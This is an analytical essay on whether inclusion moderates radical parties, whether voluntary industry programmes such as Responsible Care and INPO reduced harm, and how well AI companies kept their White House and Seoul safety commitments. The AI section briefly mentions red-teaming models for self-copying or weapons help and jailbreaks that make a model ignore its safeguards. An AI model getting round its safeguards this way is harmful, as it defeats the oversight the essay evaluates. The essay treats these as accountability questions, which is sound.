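Israel's religious nationalists had taken part in elections and governments for decades. Shelef and Shelef (2013), in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel*, argued that this inclusion first moderated the movement and later helped its radicals. Before the state existed, the movement wanted a theocracy and had doubts about voting rights for non-Jews. To join governing coalitions, it gave up on theocracy and accepted those voting rights. In return it gained cabinet seats, state-funded religious schools and control over matters such as marriage for Jews.

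By the 1990s two parties represented the movement. The National Religious Party, later called Jewish Home, rejected violence against the state and was willing to weigh territorial concessions against the state's interests. The National Union put control of the land first and would not condemn those who used force against state institutions. Both were hawkish by general Israeli standards, so "moderate" here means moderate relative to the rest of the movement.

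Shelef and Shelef compared the 1999 and 2009 elections in 91 localities where they could assume nearly every voter was a religious nationalist. They picked these two elections because voters chose between much the same two parties in both. The table shows average vote percentages.

| Party or group | 1999 | 2009 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Religious Party / Jewish Home | 37.4 | 30.2 | −7.3 |
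| National Union | 26.8 | 31.7 | +5.0 |
| Likud (mainstream secular right) | 9.2 | 21.5 | +12.3 |
| Other religious parties | 13.1 | 6.7 | −6.4 |
| Left parties | 9.0 | 5.2 | −3.9 |
| Other right parties | 1.2 | 2.3 | +1.1 |
| Marginal parties | 3.3 | 2.5 | −0.8 |

They concluded that the moderate party had lost voters in two directions. Once it moved towards the mainstream, voters could more easily replace it with Likud, and there was room for a more radical rival. The second half of this argument has better support, because the National Union generally gained most where the moderate party lost most. But the other religious parties, the left and the marginal parties together lost 11 points, so as little as one point of Likud's gain may have come from the moderate party.

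The paper tests several other explanations. The moderate party did worse inside Israel than in West Bank settlements, where one would expect radicals to gain fastest, and places with more new voters did not shift further towards the National Union. The paper acknowledges that Israel's withdrawal of settlers from Gaza in 2005 probably radicalised some people. The shift may also have been temporary, which a comparison of only two elections cannot rule out. The balance of support between the two parties changed, but both kept much the same platforms throughout, so neither became noticeably more radical.

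### Radicals in office

Western Europe offers a test of whether governing moderates a party more than contesting elections does. In a 2016 book, Tjitske Akkerman, Sarah de Lange and Matthijs Rooduijn compared radical-right populist parties in several countries. They found no general move into the mainstream, and the parties mostly stayed radical on their defining issues, above all immigration. These issues won them votes, and mainstream conservatives who wanted a stricter immigration policy had little reason to demand that they change.

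Keeping such parties out of government may not work any better. Shelef and Shelef cite a comparative study by Downs, Manning and Engstrom which found that isolating and demonising extremist parties did not contain their threat to democracy.

Office might also change how politicians speak. *Populists in power* (*Party Politics*, 2026) uses a large collection of tweets to examine how taking part in government affects the communication style of populist legislators in Israel. Unlike party platforms, tweets allow a researcher to follow the same politician in and out of office. But tweets are written for the public, and a minister may post more politely while still voting for the same laws.

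### Moderation through exclusion

Tunisia's Ennahda changed most while it was shut out of politics. Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali's regime crushed the party in the early 1990s, and its leaders spent the next two decades in prison or exile. After the 2011 revolution, Ennahda won the first free election, governed with two secular parties, and accepted a constitution that did not make Islamic law a source of legislation. In an article on the party's shift from fundamentalism to conservatism, Francesco Cavatorta and Fabio Merone argued that exclusion had produced this moderation, because repression and rejection by much of Tunisian society had forced the party to reconsider what it stood for.

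Turkey's Islamists also moderated after repeated removals from power. Schwedler cites work by Eva Wegner and Miquel Pellicer on an Islamist party in Morocco that kept moderating after the government reversed earlier political openings. Even Jordan partly fits this pattern, since opposition parties there responded by working together more often when the regime restricted political freedoms around the time of its 1994 peace treaty with Israel.

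Exclusion has no reliable effect either. Omar Ashour's study of Algeria in the 1990s covered three armed groups that faced the same state. The Islamic Salvation Front gave up violence, the Armed Islamic Group tried to and failed, and the Salafi Group for Preaching and Combat became more radical. Ennahda was only partly excluded. Some of its leaders lived in European democracies, and the party negotiated with secular opponents of the regime years before the revolution. It also had reason to hope it would one day compete for power. Turkish politicians, too, could found a new party and run again after the courts closed their old one. Exclusion of this kind may moderate a party because the party expects to be able to return.

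Schwedler (2007) concluded from elections in the Middle East that inclusion was far more likely than exclusion to produce a moderate political sphere, though unlikely to remove every form of radicalism. Her conclusion is about a country's politics as a whole, so it can be true even if some of the included parties never change.

### Problems of measurement

Whether Egypt's Wasat party counts as moderate depends on the definition, so two studies can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether inclusion worked. In 2004, Wickham required a substantive commitment to democratic principles, such as pluralism, citizens' rights and the peaceful transfer of power. Schwedler noted that Wasat seemed to fall far short of this, since its leaders wanted a system based on Islamic law and its platform avoided the word "democracy". The party would count as moderate under Schwedler's own definition,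 because it was more open than the Brotherhood its founders had left. Michaelle Browers counted people as moderate if they placed themselves between two extremes, as Wasat does in its name, which means "Center". Wickham later decided that Islamists need not adopt democratic values to count as moderate.

Tactical concealment is harder to deal with. A party that benefits from looking moderate has a reason to pretend, and observers who expect deceit can dismiss any evidence to the contrary. Schwedler described how this traps Islamists, since observers assume that nobody can reason with them if they are fanatics and that they must be capable of lying about their aims if they are rational. Internal documents help, because a party has less reason to pretend to its own members. The best evidence is whether a party keeps its moderate positions once it could safely drop them, but the Turkish case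 shows that this evidence can arrive very late.

Groups that are already moderate may also be the ones that choose to enter electoral politics. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Jordan and Its Islamic Movement* (2006), Jordan's rulers had encouraged Islamists to stand for office over the previous fifty years, and Islamist leaders had chosen to take part rather than try to overthrow the regime. The Front was founded in 1992 mainly as the political wing of this cooperative movement. Some of the contrast with Yemen therefore existed before either party contested an election, so in Schwedler's comparison inclusion can explain only the change that came afterwards.

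### Co-optation

Critics of inclusion have a different worry, that it moderates challengers too much. Those in power can co-opt a challenger by giving it a place and some benefits, so that it stops pressing for the changes it came to demand. Tezcür's paradox of moderation is a version of this criticism. In Iran, reformists won the presidency in 1997 and a majority in parliament in 2000. They kept to legal and non-confrontational methods, while the Guardian Council, an unelected body of clerics and jurists, vetoed many of their bills and, in 2004, barred a large number of their candidates from standing. The reformists' moderation had won very little from the people who held the real power.

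Moderation and co-optation can look alike, because both involve giving up confrontation. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the group uses its new position against the interests of those who granted it. Jordan's Islamic Action Front did so to some extent. The opposition committee it led began with foreign policy and went on to criticise the regime's authoritarian practices. But the Front kept hoping to regain its privileged relationship with the regime, which gave it a reason not to press too hard.

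### Four conditions

Inclusion worked best where four conditions held. The conditions are inferred from a small number of cases, and none of these studies tested all four together.

Inclusion moderates a party only if the party faces a credible threat of exclusion that it can avoid by behaving well. Jordan's rulers let Islamists run within strict limits, and the Carnegie Endowment observed that the two sides came to see each other as political rivals instead of implacable enemies. Turkey's AKP was most cautious while the courts could still close it. The threat was weak in Israel, where a party needed only about 2 per cent of the vote to enter parliament, so radicals who disliked their movement's compromises could run on their own and survive.

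A party also has to receive its reward for moderating. Israel's religious nationalists gave up on a theocracy and received ministries and schools in return. Jordan reduced the reward after the Islamists' first success. According to Barsalou, they won 40 per cent of the seats in the lower house in 1989 but lost about a third of those seats in 1993 under a new electoral law, despite winning roughly the same share of the vote. They later boycotted elections for years, but Timreck reported in *The Islamist Spectrum* that they had returned by 2016 with softer rhetoric and broader coalitions, so a disappointing reward does not always end moderation. Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood fared worse, as the army removed it from power a year after it won the presidency in 2012.

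Open debate inside the group makes a change more likely to outlast the leaders who negotiated it. Schwedler's comparison is the main evidence, and Wickham reached a similar view in a different way. She argued that parties revise their core values when they cannot succeed alone, when contact with others makes their leaders receptive to new ideas, when they can justify those ideas in the movement's own terms, and when reformers can build a following and marginalise their critics. Reformers are never certain to meet the last condition, since radicals can also win the argument. Shelef and Shelef expected inclusion to backfire mainly in divided movements, where institutions give small groups much influence and where earlier moderation has left space for a radical rival.

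Finally, the group should not write the rules that bind it. The AKP accepted limits on its power while other institutions enforced them, then rewrote the constitution once it could. But rulers who write the rules alone can use them to protect themselves, as Jordan's electoral law and Iran's Guardian Council show. For this reason, Wickham proposed "inclusion with conditions", in which Islamist and secular parties would agree on a common framework for reform and electoral rules would reward coalitions across party lines. Where secular parties were too weak to be a counterweight, she would also have given a veto to an unelected body committed to democracy, such as a constitutional court.

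## What did voluntary programmes do in other industries?

Researchers can study far more companies than political parties. Since 1987, US manufacturing plants above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. Researchers can use these reports to compare thousands of plants inside and outside a programme, before and after it began.

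They also help researchers detect decoupling, which means adopting a policy on paper without changing daily practice. A company can write an environmental policy, appoint someone to run it and train its staff, yet still release as many toxic chemicals as before.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including careful firms, because most people could not tell one chemical company from another. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies in the United States fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Nash, who studied trade associations' codes, observed that associations impose them only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

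The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, which Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop date to the mid-1980s. By 2000, the industry had adopted versions of it in 45 countries. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The US version had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

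The codes specified what a company had to organise, without setting targets for the results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how large the reduction should be. According to King and Lenox, a company could satisfy it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was gentle. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the report, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel members, but at the time King and Lenox were writing, it had never done so for failure to meet the requirements. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties the association could impose. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment instead, holding thousands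 of meetings a year where leading companies could pressure laggards.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry.

Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were companies whose plants polluted heavily for their size and sector. The selection effect here was therefore towards polluting firms rather than careful ones, probably because a company with a poor record had more to gain from a respectable label.

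Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in relative emissions was modest, at about 0.045 a year, compared with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 in yearly improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But this comparison depended on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed a real effect. They were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

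King and Lenox also ran a version of the difference-in-differences test. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their toxicity-weighted emissions rose by 10.8 percentage points, with other factors held constant. For members, the rise was 9.1 points smaller, at 1.7 points. They suggested that the programme may have done more to cut non-members' emissions than members', perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that had not joined. If so, the comparison understates the programme's effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were relative to non-members.

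The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise a large reduction since joining, even if the programme had caused none of it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the selection effect with instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but have no other influence on the outcome. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join the programme, and if it does, its plant in Louisiana joins too. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change what the Louisiana plant emits, so any change there is probably due to the programme. This method assumes that Dow does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

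A working version of the study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. In an ordinary regression, pollution per employee was about 20 per cent higher at members' plants. Most of that gap came from the kind of company that joined. After correcting for this, the gap was 3 to 5 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Plausible effects of membership ranged from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase.

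The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, found a worse effect. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of reductions. The change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, but neither version found that joining reduced pollution on average.

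A programme might make pollution worse by hiding it. When every company displays the same label, campaigners and customers find it harder to single out the worst polluters, an effect King and Lenox called a "smoke screen". In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) discussed several such problems. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may relax once they have the label (moral hazard), and companies may enjoy the industry's better name while others do the work (free riding).

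### Accidents

The same programme seems to have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

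The smaller figure is easier to believe. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, counts accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12. The larger estimate implies that without the programme the members' rate would have been 4.31, nearly four times that of the other plants. Members did have bigger plants in dirtier branches of the industry, but this is a very large difference to attribute to hidden hazards. The larger estimate is also based on roughly 126 accidents at members' plants, and met only the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance.

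If membership did improve safety without reducing pollution, this is probably because companies had a stronger financial reason to prevent accidents than to cut emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran pointed out that an accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and that closer attention from senior managers can prevent some accidents quite cheaply. Workers also have an obvious interest in a safe plant. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and since the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, a company that cut them might gain nothing. For both safety and pollution, chief executives signed the same annual report and faced the same peers at regional meetings. Peer pressure seems to have worked where companies already had a financial reason to act.

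### What outside certification changed

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was revising the programme. Its representative Terry Yosie responded to King and Lenox's findings in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member also had to hire independent auditors to certify its management system. Critics had long asked for independent checks, and researchers could now study the effect of adding this one feature.

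*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions, and this result held under several different assumptions.

It also did not measurably improve safety. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how serious they were. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a small improvement.

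The auditors checked whether a company had a working system for setting and pursuing its goals. They did not require a particular level of emissions, so a company with a well-run system and unambitious goals could pass. This kind of certification makes it harder for a company to have no system, but a certified company could still fail to reduce its pollution.

### ISO 14001 and the theory of clubs

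ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. A company that follows it sets environmental goals, assigns people to meet them, checks progress and corrects failures. Outside auditors can then certify the company or one of its plants. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explained that the standard requires a system designed to work towards legal compliance and improvement. It does not require the company to comply with the law or perform well.

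On paper, ISO 14001 is little stricter than Responsible Care was after 2005, but its results look better. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) takes its title from the standard's light monitoring and mild sanctions. In that study of more than 3,000 facilities, certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for each plant's past emissions and compliance.

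They treat a voluntary programme as a club. Its members share a good reputation, which the club can deny to outsiders, and one company's use of it doesn't leave less for the others. A company could improve its environmental record alone, but few customers or regulators would notice. If it joins, the same effort also earns it a name they recognise. For this to work, the reputation has to be worth more than it costs to earn, and monitoring has to keep out companies that take the label without doing the work.

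A simplified calculation shows why a club needs both. Let R be what the reputation is worth to a company, C the cost of meeting the standard, and p the chance that a shirker is caught and loses the reputation. Then:

gain from complying = R − C

expected gain from shirking = (1 − p) × R

A company does better by complying when the chance of getting caught (p) times the value of its reputation (R) is greater than the cost of compliance (C). Suppose the reputation is worth 100 and compliance costs 30. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the company expects to end up with 90 if it shirks and 70 if it complies, so it shirks. If the chance is 50 per cent, it expects only 50 from shirking, so it complies. But if the reputation is worth only 20, the company will shirk even if it is certain to be caught, because complying costs more than the reputation is worth.

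In Responsible Care's early years, the chance of being caught (p) was close to zero because nobody outside the companies checked. The theory therefore predicts the shirking that researchers found. After 2005, auditors were more likely to catch a company without a management system, but hardly more likely to catch one with a good system and high emissions.

Prakash and Potoski (2009), in *ISO 14001 and firms' environmental and regulatory performance*, consider a voluntary environmental programme effective only if its members do more than they would have done on their own. It is still uncertain whether ISO 14001 meets this test, because other studies have found mixed results. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak found in 2005 that certification reliably indicated that a plant had a management system, but not that its emissions would fall.

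Selection may account for part of the difference between ISO 14001 and certified Responsible Care. Plants usually seek ISO certification one at a time, often because a customer wants it or a manager believes in it. An enthusiastic manager might have cut pollution anyway, and emissions data don't include managers' attitudes. Members of Responsible Care had to get certified or leave their trade association, so reluctant members were certified along with enthusiastic ones. Many may also have had management systems already, in which case the audits added little.

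### When and why companies joined

When a company joins a voluntary programme can indicate how seriously it takes the commitment. In Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement of the 1990s, US electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gas emissions. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho studied the agreement in work that an EPA workshop volume lists under the question "Are Late Joiners the Free Riders?"

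Utilities that joined the programme did not, as a group, cut emissions significantly more than non-participants. But those that joined at the start tended to make substantive changes, while late joiners more often cooperated only symbolically. The early joiners faced more political pressure in their states and had closer ties to the industry's trade association, and they needed the programme to look credible. Once it did, other utilities could share the credit with little effort.

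Early and late joiners do not differ in every programme. King and Lenox found little evidence that companies entering Responsible Care after 1990 differed from existing members, or that heavy polluters were hurrying to join. Members already polluted more than average when the programme began, so joining early is not in itself a sign of good faith. In Climate Challenge, the pressure on the early joiners probably mattered more than when they joined.

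Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied pressure directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They examined US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to police themselves, and asked when such a promise was followed by better compliance. Under an EPA policy, a company that looks for, reports and fixes its own violations can receive a much lower penalty.

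Facilities were more likely to keep their promise to police themselves if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of enforcement or had a poor compliance record.

Inspections helped but threats did not. Short and Toffel argued that a direct threat undermines a company's own sense that it ought to comply. A simpler explanation is that some threatened companies signed to make the threat go away and had no further reason to act once it had gone, whereas regular inspections continue after a company signs. In either case, what the regulator does after a company signs matters as much as how it obtained the signature.

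### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The most favourable case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). US electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees's account of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

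INPO puts several kinds of pressure on plants that build on one another, starting with inspection. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at a site, watching operators and maintenance crews at work. Its members know what a well-run reactor looks like, so they are hard to impress with paperwork. They compare what they see with INPO's standards and give the plant a grade.

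INPO then shares the grades at a yearly meeting of its member companies' chief executives, who can act on them. Each executive learns how the others' plants have performed. An executive whose plant got a bad grade has to face colleagues who understand what it means and whose own businesses are put at risk by the plant's poor performance. INPO normally keeps its reports from the public, partly so that workers will speak openly to the inspectors.

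The electricity companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plants to carry property insurance, so a company cannot easily leave INPO and keep operating as before.

INPO has the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC. The NRC then inspected the plants itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

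Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows why the regulator mattered. INPO, the industry's own body, repeatedly criticised the plant's management in the 1980s, with little result while the reactor was running and earning money. In 1987 the regulator, the NRC, closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leadership a severe assessment, and the top executives left.

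Nuclear power also had advantages that other industries lack. King and Lenox noted that it had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them. Most electricity companies at the time were regional monopolies, and government commissions set their prices. A company would not lose customers by teaching others how to run a reactor safely, and it could often recover the cost of improvements through its rates.

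Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and emergency shutdowns became much less common in the 1980s. But nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company that ran a nuclear plant had joined, which left no outsiders for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that this is a common problem in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO's inspections also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had inspected the plant in earlier years too, and had also missed the damage.

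### Which features go with real change

The table sets the programmes side by side.

| Programme | Who checks members | Penalty for shirking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Members assess themselves | Expulsion, in theory | Emissions no better than non-members', possibly worse; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors examine the management system | Loss of certification and membership | No further effect detected on emissions or accidents |
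| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors examine the management system | Loss of the certificate | Lower emissions and better compliance in Potoski and Prakash's studies; mixed results elsewhere |
| Climate Challenge | Members report their own progress | None | No overall difference; early joiners did more than late ones |
| INPO | Peers inspect the plant at work | Embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Probably large, but with no comparison group |

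The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives Andrew King's list of what effective programmes share. These programmes use outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. They also have clear and impartial evaluation, and a forum for members to negotiate new rules as conditions change. INPO fits this description well. Responsible Care before 2005 had plenty of forums but no impartial evaluation and little discipline.

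What evaluators examine also seems to matter. INPO's teams watch people operate a reactor, whereas Responsible Care's auditors examined a management system. Companies have less room to decouple policy from practice when inspectors see the conduct itself. The accident findings suggest that self-interest matters too, since companies made the changes that were cheap and likely to save them money.

The evidence on whether individual programmes worked is stronger than the evidence on which features make a programme work. King and Lenox, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, studied thousands of plants and had a real comparison group, so their failure to find lower emissions among members should be taken seriously. The case for sanctions comes mostly from comparing a handful of programmes that also differ in many other ways. INPO has tougher penalties than Responsible Care, but it also has fewer members,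 weaker competition between them, and a more frightening type of accident to prevent. King and Lenox hypothesised that a programme needs sanctions from "informed outsiders".

Like the research on parties, these studies measured conduct much better than norms. Short and Toffel inferred something about motives from how facilities behaved under different kinds of pressure, but they could not observe them directly.

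The 2005 change to Responsible Care comes closest to testing a single feature, because it added outside certification while the industry and many of the companies stayed the same. Certification is the feature that reformers most often ask for, but neither study of the change detected any benefit from it.

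## Do AI developers do what they promised?

Researchers checking whether AI developers kept their promises must rely mostly on what the developers publish. US chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions every year, but no comparable register records how AI companies test and guard their models. The published information is enough to check some promises, but others are worded so loosely that almost any conduct would satisfy them.

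### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight promises that seven companies made that July. The easiest to check is the promise to report on every significant new model, including the results of safety tests. It is nearly as easy to check whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems (a "bug bounty") and whether it marks AI-generated images and audio so that people can recognise them.

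Two of the promises concern precautions that the public cannot see, so outsiders can check whether a company describes them but not whether they work. The companies said that their own staff and outside experts would attack each major new model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). The testers would check, for example, whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could copy itself. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model, by limiting access to staff who need it and watching for threats from insiders.

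The other three promises are vaguer. The companies would "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, "prioritize" research on harms to society, and support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer. The text gives no amounts or deadlines. The only specific commitment is that each company will set up or join a forum for developing shared safety practices.

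In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made further promises at the AI summit in Seoul. They repeated most of the White House list, and each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a database entry that reproduces the text, lists what a framework must contain. The company must set thresholds, the levels of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It must also describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or release the model.

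Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. Judging the contents is harder, because each company chooses its own thresholds. Under the text, it "should be possible" to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the thresholds need not be numerical. A company may also withhold information if it judges that publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

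### Scoring the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. These were the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The White House widened the commitments for the September group to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one, instead of only models more powerful than any in the industry. Without this change, a company that trailed the leaders might never have released a model that the commitments covered.

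The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the White House text. They looked for evidence only in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 363 of 480 cases (about 76 per cent). The whole team discussed the remaining cases until everyone agreed.

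The promise to protect model weights was scored on three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Anthropic earned a point for security because it had described measures such as controls that require two people to act together, and another because its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the framework discussed access management in general without specifically mentioning the weights, so its score was 67 per cent. Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights, but this method gives no credit for precautions a company does not describe.

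OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67 per cent on this promise, and Amazon and Google scored 33. The paper is inconsistent about Palantir. Its detailed results give Palantir all three points, for an average of 22.9 per cent across the sixteen companies, but its introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, and its abstract reports an average of 17 per cent. Changing Palantir's score from 100 to 0 lowers the average to 16.7 per cent, which seems to explain the difference. On either figure, companies gave less public evidence for this promise than for any other.

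| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

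The average company scored 53 per cent across all 30 indicators (52 per cent in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference version). OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The 92 per cent average for marking images and sound is inflated because companies that make no models for generating them, including Anthropic, received full marks by default. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84 per cent, still higher than for any other promise.

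Every company had published its models' capabilities, which it needs to do anyway to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The researchers judged that no company had done enough to help citizens understand the technology. These results partly resemble those in the chemical industry, where companies did best at what already served their interests. Bug bounties are an exception, because half the companies scored zero on that promise even though publicising a bounty helps a company by getting more people to look for flaws.

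### What a yes-or-no score misses

A company that does the minimum to meet a commitment can earn the same point as one that fulfils it thoroughly. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He said the bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta met the wording of the promise but left out important problems such as jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said OpenAI's bounty did not cover problems with its models at all. Yet Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outside reports. OpenAI may have improved its programme by then, or the two assessments may have used different standards.

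OpenAI also earned all three points for red-teaming. But Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests in one week for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. According to a whistleblower, staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The scoring rules excluded press reports, and no indicator covered how long the tests took.

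Vague promises are harder still to score. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step, whatever else the company did. They therefore gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter with some of the companies' own claims. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence that it had shared something beyond what was already public.

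### Do members improve, or do the better prepared join?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September.

These figures cannot show that joining improved any company's conduct, because the study has no scores from before July 2023 and does not include any companies that never signed.

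The two gaps also largely overlap, because six of the seven early signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, which is below the average for companies that signed later. This is only weak evidence that signing early made little difference by itself, because Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

A small part of Forum members' advantage comes from the scoring. Membership generally earned a company the points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. If we leave out these two indicators, the gap narrows from 34 points to about 30.

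Most of the rest probably reflects which companies joined. Forum members have advanced models to red-team and large staffs to write the reports. Some other signatories mainly build products on models that someone else trained, so promises about model weights hardly apply to them. The researchers also suspected that the promises better suited the early signatories' business practices. Some of the promised conduct also came before the promise. In March 2023, four months before it signed, OpenAI described how outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4.

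Joining the Forum could still have had some effect. Four of the seven companies founded it within days of promising to set up or join such a body, and it has since published guidance on putting safety frameworks into practice. The founders averaged 78 per cent, while Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, each scored 67 per cent. Longer membership may have raised the founders' scores, or the companies that founded the Forum may already have been the best prepared.

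A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to what companies had published by June 2023, and to developers that never signed, such as Mistral AI and xAI. Wang and colleagues also recommended that signatories report after six months on what they had done about each promise, partly to show which actions they would not have taken without the commitments. The White House had not asked for such a report.

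### Safety frameworks after Seoul

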